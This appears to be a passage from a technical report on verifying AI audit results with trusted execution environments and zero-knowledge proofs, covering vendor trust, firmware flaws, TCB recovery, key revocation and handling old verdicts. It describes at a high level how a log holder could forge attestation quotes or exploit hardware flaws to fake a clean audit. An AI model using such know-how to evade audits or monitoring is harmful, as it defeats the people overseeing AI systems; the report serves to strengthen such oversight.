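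Reading the firmware would help more, but the vendors publish only parts of it. Even if they published all of it, an auditor could not tell from a quote which build the chip was running, because AMD derives the signing key from the firmware's version number. If AMD signed a special build with an ordinary version number, the chip would use its ordinary key. A log holder with such a build could obtain a normal-looking quote that contained a false measurement.

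The silicon may also differ from the published design. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who hid a malicious change in the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cutting a chip open to inspect it also destroys it, so the audit would have to run on a chip that had not been inspected this way.

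Independent certification does not yet remove the need to trust the vendor. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI has certified several TEEs under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security testing, but none that can prove remotely what code they run. When the paper appeared in October 2025, the scheme had no test profile for that capability. Users therefore had to rely on the vendors' documentation and on whatever flaws outside researchers happened to find.

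### Who decides that a version is current

The auditor also relies on the vendor to say which firmware is safe, and the vendor may know of a flaw months before its customers do, as AMD did with Fabricked.

AMD had a good reason to stay silent, since publishing early would have helped attackers before customers could install the fix. But this means that "up to date" refers only to the fixes the vendor has announced. The vendor also decides what counts as a flaw, and both AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks. An auditor can set a stricter minimum version, but only for flaws it knows about.

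### Whether vendors deserve this trust

Supporters argue that the auditor has to trust somebody, and that a chip vendor is a better choice than the company under audit. AMD has no stake in whether 12 sessions broke a rule, whereas the log holder may face a penalty. If a forged quote became public, AMD could lose customers who have nothing to do with AI audits.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) takes a similar view of cloud computing. It acknowledges that enclaves create a new dependency on the hardware vendor, but considers collusion between a vendor and a cloud company extremely difficult to carry out, let alone keep secret. It recommends enclaves for security-critical applications wherever they are affordable. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation to whole data centres and combining it with tamper-evident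 cameras and access controls, so that operators could prove to customers and regulators what their machines are running. According to the paper, the necessary standards do not exist yet.

The vendor's commercial interest is a good reason to expect that it will not commit deliberate fraud. It gives little assurance against a bribed employee, an intruder in the certificate service or a secret government order, because the vendor's interests do not determine what happens in those cases. ANSSI notes that the technology's threat model does not cover attacks by manufacturers, their suppliers or anyone powerful enough to coerce them. It is also more sceptical than the Swiss agency about the hardware itself, and says enclaves are not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator.

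The two agencies partly answer different questions. The Swiss brief compares an enclave with an ordinary cloud server, and the enclave is clearly better. ANSSI considers whether an enclave can replace trust in the operator, as it would have to in the January audit on the log holder's machine. It advises choosing a trustworthy provider or using dedicated hardware in a controlled place.

Gloria Z wrote her essay during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. She thinks years of attacks and repairs can resolve most of the flaws in enclaves, and that open designs are achievable with enough effort. She is less sure about the vendors' control of the keys, which she considers a problem with no settled solution. She still wants more investment in enclaves.

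Some critics reject TEEs altogether. For decades, companies have used protected hardware to enforce copy protection and to stop people from running the software they choose on devices they own. The critics think the technology gives control to its manufacturer instead of its owner, and they expect governments to turn privacy-preserving monitoring into ordinary surveillance.

The complaint about ownership is weaker for a log audit, because the enclave is meant to stop the machine's owner from changing the query, and the owner can agree to this in a contract. The worry about surveillance is harder to dismiss. A new image is all it would take to replace the January query with one that lists every customer who mentioned a political party. The log holder could refuse to release its decryption key to that image, unless a law required it to accept any query the government sent.

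### How much pressure the vendor faces

In a private audit between two companies, physical access to the server is probably a bigger risk than the hardware vendor. The shop with the refund agents could attach a device costing less than $1,000 to its server far more easily than it could corrupt someone at AMD, so the auditor's money is better spent on a neutral host than on a second vendor.

When a regulator inspects a large AI developer, the vendor may have more to lose, because the developer could be one of its largest customers and the two companies may have invested in each other. But a regulator has powers that a private auditor lacks. A law could require the vendor to show its designs to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, log every certificate it issues and report any special firmware. A foreign developer may instead fear that the regulator's government could order the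 vendor to help it read the logs.

Rival states cannot rely on trust in hardware vendors. Gloria Z says a rival state could have leverage over vendors, physical access to data centres and large intelligence services. She thinks it is probably unacceptable to depend only on vendors from one country. She also doubts the market will solve this, since companies gain little by making commercial products resistant to a state adversary. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which deals with this situation, does not expect rival states to trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, or even their own.

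### Requiring two vendors to agree

The January audit could run the query on an AMD machine and an Intel machine, and accept "false" only if both sign it. The log holder would then have to defeat both. If A and B are the events that it can forge a result on each machine, the chance of a successful forgery is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose the log holder has a 5% chance of being able to break the AMD machine and a 5% chance of being able to break the Intel machine. If the failures are independent, the chance that it can break both is 0.25%. If it can also break the Intel machine in half the cases in which it can break the AMD machine, the chance is 2.5%, so adding a second machine only halves the risk.

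If an Intel server and an AMD server both run the query in the log holder's data centre, their failures are unlikely to be independent. The equipment used for the TEE.fail attack works on both, so someone who can attack one can probably attack the other. A bug in the program that reads the log would be present on both servers. An LLM judge would probably run on NVIDIA GPUs in both cases. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California, so one government could put pressure on all three.

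If someone other than the log holder hosts the machines, adding a second machine nearly doubles the log holder's risk of a leak, from 5% to almost 10% if the risks are independent. A compromised machine could also signal one bit by returning a wrong answer that makes the two machines disagree, so the parties need to limit unexplained disagreements.

A cheaper variant adds a second signer to the same machine. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, asks whether companies can keep the protection of Intel and AMD enclaves while depending less on the vendors' root keys. A TPM from another manufacturer, which DCEA already uses to prove a machine's location, could provide the second signature. Someone with access only to Intel's certificate service could not then forge the complete evidence. But the TPM records what the start-up software reports to it, so it would not reveal a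 backdoor in the processor.

### An audit without a jointly trusted chip

The system overview goes further and does not rely on any processor that both sides trust. It proposes at least three small computer clusters in a guarded, air-gapped room at the company's data centre. The company trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts a third. The clusters use different hardware, software and suppliers. They all receive the same data, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match.

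Optical fibre splitters copy the incoming data to each cluster and the outgoing result to both sides. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can check with a microscope. The company controls the device that sends the result out, so a signal hidden in the verifier's light pulses or timing does not pass through. The verifier receives a copy of what the device sends and can tell if the company has changed the result.

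In the January audit, the auditor could run the query on its own computer and would not need a vendor's certificate as proof. A backdoor in one cluster could block the result but not change it. Because every cluster handles readable logs, confidentiality would depend on the room keeping data from escaping through radio signals or power lines. According to the paper, even a few leaked bits could matter.

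Nuclear inspectors have used a similar principle in CIVET, a warhead inspection system that analyses secret radiation measurements and shows them only whether the object passes. But the paper reports that after three decades of work on electronics for nuclear treaties, the only electronics both sides could trust were extremely simple chips. An audit with an LLM judge is much more complex. The proposed system is still a working draft, and guarded rooms with three clusters would be excessive for most commercial audits.

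### What open designs would change

OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip, and Caliptra is an open design for the part of a larger chip that measures firmware and holds the chip's identity. Gloria Z cites them as evidence that hardware can become easier to audit, and notes that some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks.

With such a component in the January machine, outside experts could check how the chip measures its firmware and signs reports, and look for a backdoor like the one with the secret number. They would still have to trust the rest of the processor, including the memory controller and the internal network that Fabricked exploited. They also could not confirm from the design alone that the factory had built the component faithfully.

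With an open design, the vendor also still controls the certificate authority. Gloria Z mentions that a key could be tied to one chip using a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences. The vendor would not have to generate the key, but somebody would still have to confirm that it came from a genuine chip. The auditor could do this in person before sealing the machine and then accept only that key.

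*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* notes that vendors may hesitate to pay for open firmware, published documentation and outside audits because they cannot be sure of a return. Large customers and regulators could change this by making openness a condition of purchase. Showing the design only to selected experts would be easier to arrange, but everyone else would then have to trust those experts.

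### The cost of a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the processor vendor from the evidence. It shows that the log holder knows secret data w for which:

C(x, w) = y

In the January audit, C is the query, x is the hash h and the approved list, w is the log, and y is the answer. The log holder can produce the proof on any computer, and the auditor verifies it on its own computer. A faulty or rigged processor in the log holder's computer could make the proof invalid, but it could not make a false answer pass verification if the proof system is sound.

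The difficulty is the computing time. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If the cost grows in proportion to the text, a January session of 10,000 tokens takes about 65 minutes. The table assumes a rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour and compares the cost with the earlier estimate for an LLM judge in an enclave:

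| Sessions the judge reads | GPU-hours for the proofs | Cost of the proofs | Cost in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | about 1.1 million | about $1.6 million | $12,700 |
| 10,000 that ordinary code has selected | about 10,900 | about $16,300 | $127 |
| 300 chosen at random | about 330 | about $490 | about $4 |

The comparison makes the proofs look better than it should, because the enclave estimate is for a much larger and more capable model. In the zkLLM tests, proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a model 50 times as large would take about seven times as long if that trend continued. The table also leaves out the work of proving that the sessions match h, which would require the log holder to hash about 40 GB of text inside the proof system.

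The system overview suggests proving only a random sample of a company's computations. This takes little compute and can show that the company misreports at most a small share of them. But 300 random proofs would almost certainly miss all 12 violations in the January log, just as 300 random checks would miss 12 deleted sessions.

Reading only the 10,000 selected sessions is more realistic, and a large AI company could afford it today. The log holder would also have to prove the selection, since it could otherwise leave out the 12 sessions when selecting. According to a survey that the paper cites, specialised hardware should make proofs 10 to 100 times faster. With a 100-fold speedup, proving the verdicts for all million sessions would cost about $16,000, close to the price of the enclave, but this figure still assumes the smaller model.

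## Past audit results after a vulnerability is disclosed

An auditor can check a quote only against the flaws that are public on the day of the check. The enclave signed the January result on 2 February 2026, ten weeks before the Fabricked vulnerability became public. Vendors have a procedure for restoring trust in their processors after such a discovery, called TCB recovery, but it applies only to quotes produced afterwards, so the auditor still has to decide what to do with the results already on file.

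### How TCB recovery works

Intel carries out TCB recoveries so that outside parties can determine whether the machine behind a quote has the latest fixes. Every part of the TCB that Intel can update, such as the microcode, has a security version number. An Intel engineer, Anati (2016), in *TEE*, describes how each security fix raises this number and gives the processor new keys. A recovery has six steps:

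1. Private report. Somebody finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor.
2. Embargo. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret while the vendor writes a fix. According to Intel (2023), cloud companies, server makers and operating system developers validate the updates for their own products.
3. Disclosure. The vendor publishes an advisory and releases the fix, often as part of a BIOS update from the server's manufacturer.
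4. New reference data. Intel signs a new list of the versions that count as current for each type of processor. A verifier compares the quote with this list and arrives at a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".
5. Grace period. Verifiers that do not specifically request the new list continue to receive the old one.
6. Failure. The new list becomes the default, and unpatched machines no longer pass as up to date.

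After most firmware fixes, the operator also has to register the machine with Intel again to get a certificate for its new keys. In the January audit, which uses AMD hardware, the auditor reads AMD's bulletins and raises the minimum version it accepts.

### How long unpatched machines keep passing

Intel allows a grace period because an immediate change could cut off a large share of a service's users. Intel's *Platform TCB* adds that cloud companies need time to patch all their machines, so outdated ones are common after a recovery. A sample policy in the guide accepts an outdated machine if its patch level is less than seven months old.

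The grace period used to be short. In 2023, Intel changed the default list six to eight weeks after disclosure, although it sometimes postponed the change. Intel had planned to enforce one set of updates from 19 July 2022, for example, but put this off after some products malfunctioned, with 18 April 2023 as the latest target date. Since then the period has grown:

| Flaw or recovery | From private report to publication | From publication until unpatched machines fail by default |
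|---|---|---|
| ÆPIC Leak, published August 2022 | 247 days | 112 days |
| Downfall, published August 2023 | nearly 12 months | 42 days |
| Recovery of March 2024 | several flaws | 6 months |
| Four recoveries, November 2024 to February 2026 | several flaws | 12 months |

The ÆPIC Leak dates come from SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of how well SGX's updates protect real products. Intel originally planned to wait almost seven months for ÆPIC Leak. The end date of Downfall's grace period comes from Anjuna, which cites Intel's guidance.

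*Act now* (Beekman, 2025) drew attention to the longer periods. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software. The six-month figure comes from him. An Intel advisory, *2024.1 IPU* (2024), confirms the disclosure date of 12 March 2024 but not the length of the grace period. For the later recoveries, Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates, which are exactly 12 months apart.

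Beekman was mainly concerned that several lists were valid at once, and a verifier relying only on Intel's signature could not tell which was the latest. So an operator could leave a machine unpatched for a year and supply the older list. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that identify the latest list.

If the January audit had used an Intel TDX machine and Intel's default settings, the auditor would have checked the quote on 2 February 2026 against a list from November 2024. A machine without the fixes from May and August 2025 could have passed. Intel disclosed CVE-2025-30513, the TDX flaw that lets a host switch on debug mode, on 10 February 2026, but the default list will not reject unpatched machines until 10 February 2027.

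A cloud company with thousands of servers may need this much time, but a monthly audit on one machine does not, so the auditor should request the "early" version of the reference data and check its number. The auditor should also download the data directly from Intel, because a log holder that supplies it through its own server can choose which version the auditor sees.

Even a strict auditor has to wait for a vulnerability's fix to reach the machine. SGX.Fail examined six SGX vulnerabilities and found that computer makers took almost two months after disclosure to release BIOS updates. Some products had the fix before disclosure, while others got it several months later or never.

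### What operators did after a disclosure

Secret Network is a blockchain with encrypted transactions. When researchers studied it in 2022, every participating computer stored the same master seed in its SGX enclave, and anyone who extracted the seed could decrypt all private transactions since the chain began. SGX.Fail reports that the researchers bought an inexpensive PC vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, registered it by following the network's public instructions, and extracted the seed.

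The flaw and the attack code had been public since 9 August, but Intel's attestation service still accepted unpatched machines. On 4 October, three days after the researchers reported their finding, Secret Network stopped all new registrations. It readmitted unaffected processor types on 2 November and could admit patched machines once Intel completed its recovery on 29 November.

The freeze did not reveal whether anyone else had already taken the seed. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the computers registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That estimate excludes attackers who used a legitimate computer to pass the seed to a vulnerable one without creating a registration entry. An attacker who obtained an encrypted copy of the seed before the freeze could also extract the seed years later. Secret Network began work on a way to change the seed, but a new seed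 would protect only future transactions.

In 2025, the researchers behind WireTap used a forged quote to join Secret Network's test network and received its seed, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts. A recovery could not have stopped them, because WireTap is a physical attack.

PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs on a computer, shows why operators tolerate outdated machines. It uses SGX to protect the keys that decrypt the discs. Its developer, CyberLink, would lose customers if it required BIOS updates, so the program also runs on unpatched processors. SGX.Fail used Foreshadow, by then four years old, to extract the attestation keys from one such machine. With those keys, CyberLink's enclave code could be run outside SGX, and CyberLink's server still sent it the disc keys.

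A log holder could make the same commercial argument, because patching means restarting machines that its business uses. The auditor can avoid the dispute by requiring a separate machine for the audit.

### Revoking a single stolen key

If someone steals one machine's key, Intel can add the key's certificate to a revocation list. It did this after TEE.fail set up a bot that forged quotes with a genuine Intel key. Intel asked everyone who verifies quotes to download a revocation list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after TEE.fail published the attack. The sample program that TEE.fail supplied for checking the bot's quotes kept accepting the forgeries because it contained an old copy of the list.

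An auditor's software could easily have the same fault. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, verifiers must store the lists locally in production, and each copy is valid for 30 days. A verifier could therefore accept a revoked key for up to a month. Intel's verification library warns the user when a list has expired, but if the user ignores the warning, the verifier might never detect the revocation. The auditor should download a fresh list on the day of the audit and again a month later, to catch revocations that came too late for the first check.

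Revocation also depends on someone reporting that a key was stolen. The TEE.fail researchers disclosed their key extraction, but a log holder that had extracted its own machine's key would not report it. Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* that someone could extract a second-hand processor's key months or years before the buyer installs the processor.

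If a vendor plans no fix, as with the attack described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, the auditor has to rely on revocation and on controlling who can open the machine.

### Secrets that cannot be recovered

The host can forge a verdict only if it exploits a flaw before it delivers the result. But if it kept the encrypted logs and the enclave's sealed key, it can read the logs using a flaw that researchers discover years later.

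Updating the machine does not protect old copies of data sealed before the update. Anati explains that on SGX, patched software can derive the sealing keys of older versions so that users keep access to their data, while older software cannot derive the newer keys. Data that the enclave seals after the update is therefore safe from the old flaw. But an attacker with an old copy of the sealed data can open it by returning the machine to the vulnerable version, if the machine still allows that.

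The auditor-in-a-box design is vulnerable to later key extraction because an enclave on the AI lab's own machine seals the only key to users' stored conversations. If the lab extracted this key, it could read every conversation it had promised not to read. Using a new key pair each month and deleting the old private keys would limit the damage only if the lab had not kept copies of the old sealed keys.

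The January protocol avoids most of the problem because the enclave creates the key sk for one run and never saves it. Once the enclave has stopped, nobody can decrypt a recording of the encrypted messages unless somebody took the key during the run. In that audit the log holder is also the host, so the secret most at risk is the auditor's query, if the auditor wanted to hide it.

If a cloud company hosted the audit, the log holder should treat a disclosed flaw as a possible data leak. It can replace any passwords and access keys in the logs, but not a customer's complaint or medical details, and it may have to inform the people concerned.

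### Whether an old verdict still counts

Suppose the auditor received "false" on 2 February and read about Fabricked on 14 April. The auditor would first check the firmware version in the stored certificate. AMD had released fixes for its main server processors by mid-December, so the machine may already have had one. If the certificate shows a fixed version, the log holder could not have used Fabricked, which makes the processor sign a false measurement but does not reveal the signing key for a newer version. On an EPYC 7003, the version does not prove which firmware was running, because a log holder that has extracted the root seed can sign as any version.

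If the machine was unpatched, the log holder could have forged the result, provided it knew about the flaw ten weeks before the public did. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the log contains a violation. Let q be the probability that a log holder with a violation forges the answer. If the query itself makes no mistakes, the probability of a violation after a "false" is:

P(violation | "false") = (p × q) / (p × q + 1 − p)

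With p = 10%, an illustrative figure, the formula gives:

| Chance of forgery (q) | Chance of a violation despite "false" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

If q is 100%, the auditor learns nothing from the audit. For the January result, q depends on what the log holder could do on 2 February, when an attacker had to discover the flaw independently or learn of it through a leak. The disclosure might raise the auditor's estimate of q from 1% to 5%. For a "false" result from an unpatched machine in May, with the attack code public, 50% would be more realistic.

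These doubts apply to a "false" result, which favours the log holder. If the auditor had hosted the machine, the log holder could reasonably question a "true" result.

The same result can come into doubt more than once. Mior became public in November 2026, and AMD's firmware fix for it was dated 12 August, more than six months after the audit. If AMD lists the January machine's processor as affected, no firmware available on 2 February would have protected it. An auditor who kept the result in April because the machine had the Fabricked fix would then have to reconsider it in November.

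### What a timestamp can prove

The auditor knows when the result arrived, but a court or regulator that sees the file two years later does not. Someone who stole the machine's attestation key in June 2026 could produce a quote for a fictitious audit dated February. A timestamp from 2 February shows that the genuine result existed before the theft, because an outside authority signed a hash of the file together with the time.

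For this to help, the timestamp has to be earlier than the theft:

time of the timestamp < earliest time at which anyone could have had the key

The auditor often doesn't know when the key was stolen, and can't infer this from the date researchers published the attack, since someone else may have used it earlier. Tamper-evident seals provide better evidence. If an inspector found the seals intact on 1 March and broken on 1 April, the auditor could keep results timestamped before 1 March, provided the key was safe when the auditor sealed the machine.

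A timestamp does not help if the log holder was already exploiting a flaw during the audit. The forged "false" existed on 2 February, so the timestamp authority would have correctly signed its hash. For this reason, a timestamp does not protect the January result against Fabricked or Mior.

The authority's signature can also become unreliable if somebody steals its key or breaks the hash function it uses. An auditor who needs the file for many years should have another authority timestamp the whole file again before that happens.

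### Keep, mark as doubtful, rerun or withdraw

After a disclosure, the auditor has four options, and each depends on evidence from the time of the audit:

| Response | When it is suitable | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the result | The flaw did not affect the machine, or the log holder had no reason to forge this answer | Quote, certificates, signed result and timestamp |
| Mark it as doubtful | The flaw could have affected the machine, and a rerun is impossible or still pending | The same, with the reference data from that day |
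| Rerun the query | The log still exists and matches an earlier commitment | The log's root hash, the query's source code, the image and all settings |
| Withdraw it | A reliable rerun contradicts it, or someone had the key before the run | The signed result and a list of everyone who received it |

The auditor should keep the quote and the signed Intel reference data used to check it, not just a note that the check succeeded. Checking an old quote against new reference data can fail for reasons unrelated to the original audit. According to Intel, a processor stops passing attestation after the first TCB recovery following the end of its support period. With the original reference data and a timestamp, the auditor can show that the machine met the requirements in force at the time of the audit. The auditor can use the new data separately to see which flaws the machine had.

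The reference data can also be wrong. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a forum notice by the Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel, reports that from mid-May 2025 Intel's "early" list required a BIOS update for some processors when a microcode update through the operating system was enough. A correction was planned for 8 August. Intel also acknowledges that its verification library sometimes left out relevant security advisories for TDX, although the overall status was correct. During the recovery from Downfall, developers of blockchain software noticed that Intel's service returned the old list or the new one depending on whether they typed a processor's identifier in upper or lower case. They proposed an independent, timestamped copy of Intel's lists.

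Only a rerun can replace the doubtful answer with a better one. It doesn't rely on the old quote, but it requires the log holder to supply the same log. If the auditor received the root hash before the audit, the log holder cannot leave out the 12 sessions now. If the auditor has only the hash h from the signed result, a rerun is much weaker evidence, because the sessions may already have been missing on 2 February.

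Rerunning the query in April on the same machine with new firmware would have protected the rerun against Fabricked, but Mior was still unpatched. A neutral host with another vendor's processor would be better. The two sides would have to build a new image for that processor and agree on its measurement, but they could use the same query and approved list. Ordinary code should give the same answer on the same log, so a different answer would be strong evidence of tampering or a hardware fault. An LLM judge's answers can vary even without tampering, so the auditor would have to run the query several times and compare the differences with the judge's known error rate.

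The log may no longer exist by the time the auditor needs it. The EU AI Act's minimum retention period of six months would cover the January log until the end of July 2026, which is long enough for Fabricked but not for Mior. The embargoes for ÆPIC Leak and Fabricked lasted about eight months, and Downfall's lasted almost a year, so a log holder that deletes its records after six months may have none left when the auditor needs to rerun the queries. Keeping records for 18 months would cover a year-long embargo and leave six months for the rerun, but it would not cover flaws that remain undiscovered for years.

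Storing the logs longer increases the risk of a leak and may conflict with a duty to delete personal data. For the January query, the log holder could keep a smaller table with only the session number, destination and approval for each tool call, and commit to its root separately. This table would be little use to an LLM judge that has to read whole conversations.

Intel's recovery guidance concerns new attestation quotes, so the audit contract should specify what happens to old results. It could require the log holder to keep the committed records for a fixed period and allow a rerun if a disclosed flaw affects the machine used for the audit. The log holder will want a limit on reruns, because each one exposes its data again. The two sides might share the cost, since a hardware flaw is not the log holder's fault. However, an unexplained refusal to allow a rerun should count as an adverse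 finding.

The contract should also say who informs the people relying on the result. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, audit results go into a public register, and nobody can delete them. The auditor could withdraw a result only by adding a second entry, and the software that checks the register would have to look for a withdrawal before accepting the older entry.
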